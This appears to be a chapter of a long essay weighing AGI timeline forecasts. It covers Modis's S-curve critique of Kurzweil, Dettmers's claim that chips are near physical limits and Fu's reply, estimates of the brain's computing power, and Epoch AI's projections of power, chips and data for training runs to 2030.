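The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected that no natural growth process is exponential. In his view, growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room left to grow, which produces an S-shaped logistic curve.

In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) also objected to Kurzweil's statistics. Kurzweil printed a correlation coefficient on his graphs as evidence of a good fit, but a steep straight line and a nearly flat one correlate perfectly even though neither fits the other. Modis added that the double exponential appears only when Kurzweil divides performance by price. Performance and price both follow S-curves, and the ratio of two S-curves can take many shapes. Whether a curve's shape depends on the chosen measure is also a question for METR's time-horizon graph.

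Modis's most awkward objection concerned a famous chart in the book, which shows major events in cosmic and human history occurring at ever shorter intervals. Kurzweil presented the chart as the combined evidence of 15 independent lists of milestones, but the data were Modis's own. One list had reached Modis without dates, so he supplied them. Another consisted of his guesses, and a third came from a homework assignment that a biology professor had posted online. The fifteenth was an average of 13 of the others. Kurzweil's complaint about unread books also applies to Modis, who admits that he stopped reading around page 150.

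Modis nevertheless used the same milestones for a rival forecast. Suppose that the importance of a milestone is the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and that all the great milestones are equally important. Then the change that each one brings is

change = constant / (years until the next milestone),

so a shorter gap means a bigger change. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, fitted two curves to 28 milestones from the big bang to the internet: an exponential, and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic. The bell fitted slightly better, and its peak, the inflection point of the logistic, fell in the mid-1990s. On this reading the fastest change in history was already over.

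The result depends mostly on the assumptions, and nobody can check whether the invention of writing and the discovery of DNA were equally important. Modis also concedes, in an afterthought, that people may remember recent events better than remote ones, which would make milestones appear to crowd together to people at any date in history. This bias would undermine the logistic curve as much as Kurzweil's exponential.

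The later versions use the same method with different data. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) reduces the list to 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, which Modis ranks with the internet. To limit his bias, he wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates, only a few of whom contributed, and added 25 milestones that ChatGPT suggested. The fit predicts that the next great milestone will come in 2050–2052 and add less complexity than AI.

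The milestone dates in Modis (2026), *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, show little evidence of a slowdown. The last four gaps between milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and the final one depends on his decision to date AI to 2023. If he had chosen 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, that gap would be 17 years and the acceleration would look much stronger. The fitted peak, at milestone 13.7, also lies beyond the data. The last milestone whose effect he can calculate is number 13, because the figure for AI depends on the date of a milestone that has not happened yet. The peak has also moved with the data, from the mid-1990s in the 2012 fit to around 2020.

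### What became of Modis's dates

Modis gave dates and numbers, so his forecasts are easier to check than most criticism of Kurzweil. The forecasts in this table come from the 2012 chapter.

| Modis's forecast | What followed |
|---|---|
| Transistors per microprocessor will level off at less than eight times the 2012 figure | Intel's largest processor of 2012 had 3.1 billion; Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021, about 18 times as many |
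| Internet use will stop near 72% of people in the US, 67% in the EU and, within ten years, 33% elsewhere | More than two-thirds of the world's population was online by 2024 |
| US economic growth will slow progressively from 2013 | Growth fluctuated, mostly between 2% and 3% a year, without a steady decline |
| The next great milestone will come around 2033 | Modis now dates it to 2023 |

The first three forecasts all failed because Modis predicted a ceiling that was much too low or did not exist. He allowed that a new wave of internet growth could follow a lull of about a decade, but internet use in poorer countries grew without such a lull. His method has also had successes. He fitted an S-curve to data up to 1988 and predicted that AIDS would level off at about 2.3% of American deaths in the 1990s. The figures followed the curve closely until better treatment brought them down.

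The exponential fit predicted milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, then one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis's update to his 2002 study, pointed out that none of the first three had appeared and took this as confirmation of the logistic. It suggested that the milestone the logistic predicted for 2033 might be a cluster of advances including AI and robotics. AI then arrived ten years earlier than the logistic predicted and fourteen years later than the exponential did. The logistic was closer, and the runaway version of the exponential is plainly false. But that version would have brought the singularity some twenty years before Kurzweil's date, so its failure is only weak evidence against a singularity in 2045.

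### Does a successor always arrive?

Kurzweil agrees that individual technologies follow S-curves. In the 2001 essay he predicted that Moore's law would end no later than 2019, when the features of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He argues that engineers then move to a new technology. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, relays to vacuum tubes, tubes to transistors and transistors to integrated circuits, while computing per dollar kept rising. The envelope, the overall curve that a series of S-curves traces, can stay exponential even though each S-curve levels off.

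Modis replies that the overall curve formed by successive S-curves levels off as well. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases, each wave followed an S-curve, and so did the total. An observer between the second and third waves of element discoveries could have pointed out that a new wave had followed the first, but would have been wrong to expect discoveries to continue indefinitely, because the number of stable elements is limited.

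The envelope of successive S-curves stays exponential only if new technologies arrive on time. If computing per dollar is to double every year and each new technology raises the ceiling a thousandfold, one has to take over about every ten years. If each raises it only tenfold, the interval shrinks to about 3.3 years. A double exponential requires each replacement to come sooner or bring a larger improvement than the last. Each successor must also be physically possible, and somebody has to pay for its development while the old technology is still cheaper. Finally, it has to do the same job, so a quantum computer that excels only at a few special calculations would not continue the curve for AI.

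Past successions are some evidence that another will follow, but weaker evidence than Kurzweil takes them to be. All four changes of technology succeeded. Laplace's rule, applied to that record alone, gives a probability of 5/6 that the next change succeeds and 5/8 that the next three all do. These estimates are too high, because Kurzweil chose computing after its run of successes was known. Other technologies have not kept improving in the same way. Airliners, for example, are no faster than they were in the 1960s.

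Computing has only partly moved to a new technology since 2001. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace flat silicon chips. Nanotubes have not replaced silicon, but designers have built silicon chips for the highly parallel, low-precision arithmetic of neural networks. Computing per dollar therefore kept growing, though more slowly than Kurzweil's curve required. Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher, argues that even these gains are nearly exhausted. Modis expected demand to run out before the technical gains did, as happened with faster cars and thinner pocket calculators, but the rush to build data centres has so far proved him wrong.

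However, AGI needs only enough successive technologies to reach its threshold. Modis argued in 2006 that computers would never exceed 10^25 operations per second, far below the 10^50 that Kurzweil expected them to reach eventually. But 10^25 matches the combined computing capacity of half a billion human brains on Kurzweil's higher estimate. That limit would rule out his more extravagant forecasts and still leave ample room for a machine as capable as a person.

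### How Kurzweil's other predictions turned out

Kurzweil's admirers often cite his success rate as a reason to trust the two dates. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009, most of them from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, for a success rate of 86%. He rated three as wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, who had studied AI forecasts with Kaj Sotala, had volunteers grade the 1999 book's predictions instead. He divided Kurzweil's text into statements, and each volunteer rated some of them on a scale from true to false. Their verdicts on the predictions for 2009 were split about evenly between right and wrong, which Armstrong considered good for forecasts made ten years ahead. The predictions for 2019 did much worse, and the volunteers judged more than half of them outright false. The failed predictions included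 a life expectancy of over 100 and largely invisible computers, with images projected straight into the eye.

The gap between 86% and about half comes largely from who graded the predictions and how literally they read them. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* gives the example of his claim that computers would disappear by 2010. The claim was wrong if taken literally, but it could also be read as little more than a prediction that devices would become smaller, smarter and more popular, which few people doubted. The fall in accuracy from his predictions for 2009 to those for 2019 is more informative than either score, because he made both sets in the same book. His forecasts were less accurate over the longer horizon, and the 2045 date was forty years away when he published it.

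In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published in 2024, Kurzweil keeps his forecast dates of 2029 and 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* criticises him for presenting an exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable, and Modis still expects change to slow down soon. But 2029 no longer looks eccentric beside the AI Futures Project's forecasts for white-collar work, although Kurzweil's own claim for that year is harder to meet because it includes physical work.

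## Tim Dettmers's argument that chips are near their physical limits

Kurzweil expected a new computing technology to take over whenever an old one levelled off, but Tim Dettmers thinks that no new technology will take over this time. Dettmers is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI. He is known for methods that let AI models run on low-precision numbers, so he understands AI hardware better than most critics of AGI forecasts. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a blog post of 10 December 2025, he argues that forecasters treat computation as an abstract idea when it is a physical process, and that engineers have almost finished improving it.

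### From moving data to the end of scaling

Dettmers starts from the fact that computation happens in physical space, so a chip has to move data to where it will be used before combining it. Smaller transistors make combining data much more efficient but help less with moving it. His example is the cache, a small memory on the processor itself. Chips have several levels of cache built with the same technology, and the larger ones are slower because their data is further from the circuits that do the arithmetic. Memory now takes up most of a chip's area. According to Dettmers, a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 operations per second, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

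Dettmers also thinks that the performance per dollar of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features that designers can add only once. These include 16-bit numbers, circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, fast memory stacked beside the processor, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. He reports that chipmakers have already adopted his own research findings on which low-precision formats are best.

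Dettmers also argued that better software would not keep the trend going, because the transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models, is already close to physically optimal. The remaining gains would come from arranging chips better in racks and data centres, and he expected those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers bases his forecast on both this limit on chips and a claim about progress in general, that each equal improvement in AI takes a multiple of the resources the previous one took. While GPUs improved exponentially, they offset most of the resulting growth in cost. Without better GPUs, developers have to pay for all of it. Dettmers accepts that bigger training runs produce better models, but he gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years" before further improvement became physically infeasible.

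"Infeasible" is too strong for what he describes. Even if chips stop improving and the next model needs ten times as many, the developer can still buy them. The limit is cost, which leaves room for progress that needs no extra computing. Dettmers writes that small Chinese companies have reached frontier performance with modest resources, and his own work is a good example of such progress. In 2024 he took a model with 8 billion parameters that could solve essentially none of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The model often misspelled the names of functions, so he added a search for the closest match, and its score rose to 7%. Making sure its commands were properly closed raised the score to 14%, and further fixes raised it to 24%, with the same model on the same kind of hardware.

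### What Dettmers means by AGI

Dettmers counts physical work as part of AGI and criticises people in the San Francisco Bay Area for leaving it out. He argues against capable robots mostly on economic grounds. He says that data from the physical world cost too much to collect, that factories already have specialised machines, and that a robot that saves two minutes of unloading the dishwasher is hardly worth buying. This fits poorly with his remark that physical tasks make up the largest sector of the economy. If so, a machine that could do the work still done by hand would be extremely valuable. Waymo's half a million rides a week are a small sign that customers will pay for such machines.

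The definition also makes the title *Why AGI Will Not Happen* sound more pessimistic about AI than Dettmers is. Someone could agree with everything in the post and still expect AI to do most office work. In January 2026 he wrote that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, should write more than 90% of all code and text. He also disclosed that an AI model had produced over 95% of the post's text from his spoken notes.

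### Why shrinking transistors stopped making chips faster

For about thirty years, a smaller transistor was better in almost every way. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, and the effect is called Dennard scaling. When engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor s and lower its voltage V by the same factor, its capacitance C (the charge stored per volt) also falls by s. The energy of one switch is proportional to C V^2, so it falls by s^3. The transistor can also switch s times as often, so its power falls by only s^2. Since s^2 times as many transistors fit into the same area, the chip produces no more heat than before, even though each transistor is faster.

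Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor that is switched off leaks a little current, and the leakage grows about tenfold each time designers lower the switching threshold by 60 millivolts. Voltages therefore stayed near 0.7 volts. With voltage fixed, shrinking transistors by a factor of s cuts the energy per switch only by s, while the number of transistors per area rises by s^2. At an unchanged clock rate, each generation with s = 1.4 produces 1.4 times as much heat per square millimetre. Designers responded by holding clock rates down and adding more parallel processors, which suits neural networks well. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, runs at 1.83 GHz, slower than many desktop processors of 2005.

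Energy efficiency kept improving, but more slowly. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that the number of operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards. CMOS is the standard technology for silicon chips. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* points out that some versions of Moore's law have already stopped while others are still approaching their limits, so whether someone calls this a stall depends on what they measure.

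The energy figures that Ho and colleagues collected support Dettmers's point about memory. A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as calculating with it. The whole H100 uses 0.7 picojoules per operation at full speed, so roughly four-fifths of its energy goes to work other than arithmetic.

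A chip has to use each number it fetches from memory many times to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Nvidia's B200, the newer of the two chips compared with Kurzweil's curve above, reads about 8 terabytes per second from memory, or 4 trillion 16-bit numbers. It can perform 2 × 10^15 operations in that second, so it has to use each number about 500 times to stay busy. Training reuses numbers this much because it multiplies large matrices, which involves multiplying each number by hundreds or thousands of others. When a model writes an answer for one person, the chip uses each parameter only about once per word, so its arithmetic circuits are mostly idle. Companies avoid this by answering many users at once.

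Dettmers exaggerates one detail when he writes that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. That is true of the delay along a plain wire, because the wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with length. But the energy grows only in proportion to length, and energy sets the limits on efficiency.

### How far a current chip is from each limit

The lowest of these limits comes from thermodynamics. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release heat of at least

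E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10^-21, which is kT without the ln 2, but the difference is tiny beside their other uncertainties.) Ordinary chips erase bits constantly, because a circuit that multiplies two numbers keeps the product and discards the rest.

No practical chip could work at that limit, since random heat would keep flipping its bits. Ho and colleagues assume that reliable switching needs between 10 and several hundred times as much energy, and that a 4-bit operation involves at least 30 switches and perhaps 3,000. They add the energy needed to charge the wires:

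E = C_L × L × N × V^2

Here C_L is the capacitance per metre of wire, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged per operation and V the voltage. They repeatedly drew random values from a plausible range for each quantity and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency.

The B200 draws about 1,000 watts. The table compares it, and the manufacturing methods of its generation, with several limits.

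| Quantity | Today | Limit | Factor left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of a 4-bit operation | 1.2 × 10^-13 J | 9 × 10^-20 J (Landauer, 30 erased bits) | 1.4 million |
| Energy of a 4-bit operation | 1.2 × 10^-13 J | 2 × 10^-16 J (Ho and colleagues) | 600 |
| Energy of a 16-bit operation | 5 × 10^-13 J | 3.4 × 10^-15 J (Ho and colleagues) | 150 |
| Spacing of transistor gates | 48 nm | 2.5 to 15 nm | 3 to 19 |
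| Clock rate | about 1.8 GHz | 10 GHz (light just crosses a 3 cm chip in one cycle) | 5 or 6 |

The two factors based on Ho and colleagues' ceiling differ because Ho and colleagues assume that a 4-bit operation should use a sixteenth as much energy as a 16-bit one, whereas the B200 performs only four times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones. The more cautious factor of 150 leaves about seven doublings. At one doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach the ceiling in the mid-2040s. The ceiling estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, and a ceiling five times lower would bring the date forward to the late 2030s.

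So chips are not close to their physical limits in the sense Dettmers's forecast requires. His case looks better when judged by what manufacturers know how to build. Much of the remaining improvement in Ho and colleagues' estimate depends on lower voltage, which is squared in the formula, and designers have been unable to reduce voltage since Dennard scaling ended. The industry roadmap they cite projects 0.6 volts and a reduction in gate spacing from 48 to only 38 nanometres by 2037. According to the formula for wires, those two changes would save less than half of the energy. Ho and colleagues' ceiling also doesn't account for fetching data from separate memory chips, which worries Dettmers most.

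However, the ceiling applies only to conventional chips. Ho and colleagues exclude optical connections, carbon nanotubes, circuits that calculate inside the memory, and reversible logic, which recovers most of the energy of each switch instead of losing it as heat. These technologies might let progress continue past the ceiling, but none was anywhere near replacing ordinary silicon when Ho and colleagues wrote, so they give little reason to expect progress to continue on schedule.

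Computing can also become cheaper without becoming more efficient. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If cheaper manufacturing made the chip free, the total cost would fall elevenfold. After that, only better efficiency or cheaper power could reduce it further. If chips also reached the efficiency ceiling, the total cost would fall about 2,000-fold, which is eleven doublings of computing per dollar. That is far too little for Kurzweil's ten billion brains' worth of computing for $1,000, but it would give a developer who can already afford hundreds of thousands of chips far more computing.

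### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, replied a week later. He agreed that the constraints are real but argued that developers waste most of their existing hardware. According to Together AI's summary of his case, *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), leading training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4 used only about 20% of their chips' theoretical capacity, and models answering users often used less than 10%. Fu works on making models run faster at Together AI, which runs them for customers, so he has direct experience of the subject and a professional stake in the conclusion.

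Raising chip utilization from 20% to 100% would bring a fivefold gain, though nobody expects to reach 100%. Moving training from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could double the speed again. Together, these changes would bring at most the tenfold improvement that Fu thinks possible, or a little over three doublings. That would be useful, but developers could make the improvement only once, as with the features on Dettmers's list. The low utilization also partly confirms Dettmers's premise, since waiting for data is a major reason why chips stand idle. Fu has shown that the limit is further away, but Dettmers could accept this and still maintain that a limit exists.

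Fu's other point, that models appear long after the chips used to train them, answers the forecast better. The models of 2025 reflected older hardware, and no model had yet come from a cluster of more than 100,000 latest-generation chips. Dettmers had called the improvements from scaling in 2025 unimpressive and suspected that Google's Gemini marked a plateau. If Fu was right, Dettmers was judging the new hardware by models that had not been trained on it.

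The two men disagree less about AI's usefulness. In a joint appearance on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* in January 2026, Fu said that agents could now help write GPU kernels, the programs that run directly on the chip. He considers writing them one of the hardest tests of a programmer. Dettmers told listeners to use agents or be left behind. If agents become good at writing kernels, they will help recover the wasted capacity that Fu describes.

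### The forecast against the chips and models of 2026

By December 2026, one of the two years in Dettmers's forecast had passed. Three parts of the forecast can be checked separately: that GPUs had stopped improving, that gains from larger systems were running out, and that models would level off.

Dettmers was right that growth in GPU performance per dollar has slowed, but wrong that it stopped in 2018. The V100, Nvidia's leading AI chip that year, performed about 1.25 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations per second and cost around $10,000, which works out to 1.25 × 10^13 operations per second for $1,000. The figure for the B200 is 5.7 × 10^13. Both chips have matrix circuits and stacked memory, and both figures are for 16-bit arithmetic, so lower precision cannot explain the difference. But a gain of 4.6 times in about seven years means performance per dollar doubled only every three years or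 so, roughly half as fast as the average since 2000.

In January 2026 Nvidia presented Rubin, the successor to the B200, with about 1.6 times as many transistors, 2.8 times the memory bandwidth and five times the speed when running models in 4-bit arithmetic. This is hard to reconcile with Dettmers's claim that the last significant generation of GPUs had already appeared. But the gains fit the pattern he described. The transistor count rose much less than the speed, so most of the speedup came from giving more of the chip to 4-bit arithmetic, and he had explicitly allowed for better memory.

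Building larger systems could also still bring gains. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, expected Google to install about a gigawatt of its Ironwood chips in 2026, for its own use and Anthropic's. The smallest group of these chips, 256 of them wired together closely enough to share the work of one model, has 50 terabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, that is enough for a model with tens of trillions of parameters. Nesov thought that models ten times larger than those of 2025 might follow by the end of 2026 or soon after. The companies do not publish the sizes of their best models, so outsiders cannot check his forecast of model size. But faster connections between chips address the problem that Dettmers emphasises, since they let a model keep more of its data where the chips can access it quickly.

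AI models did not plateau in 2026. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, and METR estimated that progress at Anthropic sped up, mostly because of help from AI. This is strong evidence against Dettmers's inference from chips to AI, because he expected the slowdown in chips to show up quickly in AI, though it is weak evidence that better chips were responsible for the progress. His longer deadline runs until December 2027. Whether developers can keep paying for larger clusters depends on electricity and money.

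Dettmers also made this forecast around 2020, when he wrote that chips would reach hard physical boundaries "within a couple of years", citing the size of atoms, the removal of heat and the speed of light. He thought a hundredfold gain in capability was realistic and anything beyond it was wishful thinking. He did not define capability, so nobody can score that part exactly. By outside estimates, however, the computing used for the largest training runs grew more than a thousandfold between 2020 and 2025, mostly because developers bought far more chips and ran them for longer. Dettmers had dismissed that route because he thought large clusters lose too much time to communication.

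Dettmers defined AGI differently then, requiring that it make no "silly" mistakes. He added that if stupid mistakes were acceptable and the system only had to solve problems better than people on average, his forecast would be close to a colleague's much earlier one. On that looser definition, his disagreement with the forecasters he criticises was always much smaller than his titles suggest.

### How much computing the brain does

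A physical limit on chips rules out AGI only if AGI needs more computing power than the limit allows. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* gives no figure for how much AGI needs, but Dettmers (2015) had published one ten years earlier, in a post comparing the brain with neural networks. He estimated that the brain performs at least 10^21 operations per second and concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century.

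Dettmers thought Kurzweil's estimate was out of date because it treats a neuron as a simple switch. In 2013 researchers had shown that dendrites, the branching fibres that receive a neuron's signals, produce electrical spikes of their own that help to process information. He therefore modelled each neuron as a small neural network in its own right. His calculation was

8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075 × 10^21.

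The first two numbers are the number of neurons in the brain and the number of updates per second. The first bracket stands for 10,000 synapses (connections) per neuron, each considered over five time steps. The second stands for five branches on each of 50 dendrites, also over five time steps. The result is about 54,000 times Kurzweil's higher figure of 2 × 10^16. Dettmers called it a lower bound because he had left out several other processes, including changes in which genes a neuron uses and the activity of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

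Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on “The Singularity is Nowhere Near”*, objected to the multiplication because it implies a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, although most synapses are not on that branch or even on the same dendrite. A program could instead process the synapses first and then pass their combined effect to the branches. This means adding 10,000 and 250 instead of multiplying them, which reduces the computation by a factor of about 240. The program could also store the neuron's current state and update it instead of going back over every pairing of the last five time steps, for a further factor of up to 25. Most synapses are inactive at any moment, which saves about another factor of ten. Byrnes arrived at a figure about 50,000 times lower.

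That happens to bring the estimate back almost exactly to Kurzweil's. Byrnes cautioned that the lower number was not his own estimate of the brain, since he only wanted to show that 10^21 is not a minimum. He deferred to Joseph Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report compared several methods, and its estimates mostly fell between 10^12 and 10^18, with 10^21 as an extreme upper value.

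Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, provides an independent check on Dettmers's figure of 10^21 operations per second for the brain. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so at that rate each operation could use only 1.9 × 10^-20 joules, enough at body temperature to erase about six bits. In Ho and colleagues' model, even a 4-bit multiplication takes 30 switches, each using more than the minimum energy. The brain therefore cannot be carrying out 10^21 ordinary digital operations per second. Dettmers's figure may still be the computation needed to simulate a brain neuron by neuron on a digital computer, which is different from the number of operations the brain itself performs.

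Byrnes's main argument depends on the same distinction. Neuroscientists have struggled for generations to understand the complicated circuits that neurons form to produce a regular rhythm, but a programmer can produce one with a one-line sine function. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he compares multiplying numbers directly on a laptop with using the laptop to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. In a later note he adds the case of a programmer who needed a 3 GHz computer to reproduce a 3 MHz games console perfectly, although 1990s computers running at 25 MHz had played the same games well enough.

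Byrnes concludes that 10^14 operations per second would probably be more than enough to run an AGI. He takes the number of signals that cross the brain's synapses each second, 10^13 to 10^14, and allows one operation for each. In January 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one expensive gaming computer could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, once somebody had found the right algorithm and spent a few years refining it. That condition makes the claim almost impossible to test today. He also admits that he has no worked-out justification for one of his discounts, a factor of about 100 for writing the algorithm sensibly instead of simulating neurons. His figure doesn't cover training, which could take far more computation. His argument against a minimum of 10^21 is much stronger than his case for 10^14.

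### What 20 watts shows

The human brain proves that physics permits general intelligence on 20 watts. Dettmers replies that silicon cannot match this efficiency. The brain packs its processing into three dimensions and stores information in the same synapses that process it, so it avoids most of the traffic between processor and memory. A silicon chip built that densely would overheat, and he doubts that manufacturers could ever make one reliably. He may well be right, and the brain's example does not show that a silicon machine could be as efficient.

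AGI does not have to match the brain's efficiency. Dettmers argues in the 2025 post that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not take in enough energy to support a fetus with a larger brain. A data centre is not bound by that limit, and one that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. Its chips could therefore be far less efficient than a brain and still run an AGI, if somebody could pay for the electricity.

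The next table shows the cost of the electricity needed to supply one brain's worth of computing under each estimate, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. It assumes 16-bit arithmetic and chips running at full speed. At the 20% of full speed that Fu reports for training, each estimate would require five times as many chips.

| Estimate (operations per second) | B200 chips | Power | Electricity per hour | Power at Ho and colleagues' ceiling |
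|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 10^14 | 0.05 | 50 W | half a cent | 0.3 W |
| Kurzweil, 2 × 10^16 | 10 | 10 kW | $1 | 70 W |
| Dettmers, 1.1 × 10^21 | 540,000 | 540 MW | $54,000 | 3.7 MW |

If Dettmers's estimate is right, the limits on chips matter a great deal. A single artificial worker would occupy one of the world's largest data centres, and its electricity would cost $370 an hour even with perfected silicon. If Kurzweil's estimate is right, the electricity for a machine 500 times less efficient than a brain already costs less than almost any wage, so AGI would remain within reach even if chips stopped improving.

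Present-day AI is some evidence that the lower estimate is closer. A language model that uses 200 billion parameters for each word fragment and produces 100 fragments per second performs about 4 × 10^13 operations per second, roughly 25 million times fewer than Dettmers's 2015 estimate. Models of roughly this kind already write software and prove theorems, which is far more than his estimate would have led a reader to expect, although they may lack abilities that need much more computing.

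## Power, chips, data and money: can training keep growing to 2030?

Training could stop growing even if chips keep improving, because developers might run out of electricity, chips, data or money before they reach AGI. This is a more modest claim than Dettmers's argument that chips are near their physical limits, but it is easier to test because outsiders can count power stations, chip shipments and loans.

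Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, examined these supplies in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 operations, and that number was growing roughly fourfold a year. Six more years of that growth would bring it to 2 × 10^29, about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible by 2030, but left open whether anyone would pay for it.

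### Four constraints on a training run in 2030

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for a single training run. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and a token is a word fragment or a comparable piece of an image or sound.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run it allows (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
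| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays inside the cluster | n/a | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second. It based the power requirement on Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 operations on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed 1,700 watts, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long, which spreads the energy over more time. These changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24:

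27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 6 GW.

US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024. Epoch AI thought 90 GW was achievable by 2030, with 60 GW going to uses other than AI. If one company got a third of the remaining 30 GW and devoted 80% of its share to a single training run, the run would have about 8 GW, not much more than the 6 GW it would need. Developers could pay for more power stations, since even in 2030 the power supply would cost only about 40% as much as the chips. But transmission lines take about ten years to build, and new plants were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection.

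A training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would also need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If no company can get more than a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to reach about 100 million. Epoch AI expected shortages in advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and in the memory itself. It was less worried about silicon wafers, because AI chips used only a small share of them.

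For data, Epoch AI used two rules of thumb: training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and a developer gets the most from its compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. If D is the number of tokens, the compute that a dataset can absorb is

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 D^2.

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a training run of roughly 8 × 10^28 operations. The 2030 run would need about 820 trillion tokens. Images and video might supply another 400 trillion, just enough to close the gap, but nobody knew how much a model learns about reasoning from video. Developers can also generate data with AI and keep only what passes a check, such as code that runs correctly. Epoch AI estimated that generating data this way might double the compute needed for training, and left this data out of its figures.

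The last constraint is that many steps of training must happen in sequence. Each batch of training data changes the model, so the next batch has to wait until that change is made. Within a batch, the calculation passes through the model's layers one after another, with a short delay at each. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so a training run above a certain size cannot finish in nine months, however many chips the developer buys. Epoch AI estimated that this limit is at least 15 times the size of the 2030 target.

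A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) still treated the limits on power and data as surmountable, but estimated that continued growth in training would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The projection in late 2026

Power and chips have grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's data-centre capacity was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI's 2024 projection gave the best-supplied company about 10 GW in 2030, so OpenAI would reach that level about three years early.

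Chip supply is also far ahead. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the world's stock had tripled in a year. If it keeps tripling every year, it will pass 100 million around the middle of 2027.

The largest single site is also on course to be big enough for the 2030 run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data centre, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The 2030 run needs about 13 times as many, or 3.7 doublings. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a site would be large enough in early 2029. Known construction plans imply slower growth, with a doubling time of about 11 months, because the largest site planned for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents.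 At this slower pace, a single site would be large enough in the spring of 2030, and a developer could get there sooner by connecting several sites.

There is much less public evidence about the training runs themselves. The largest run Epoch AI has estimated is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. xAI released it in July 2025, when fourfold growth from 2024 would have produced only about 2 × 10^26. From there, training compute has to grow only threefold a year to reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030. But companies disclose little about their newest models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the largest run of 2026 kept up.

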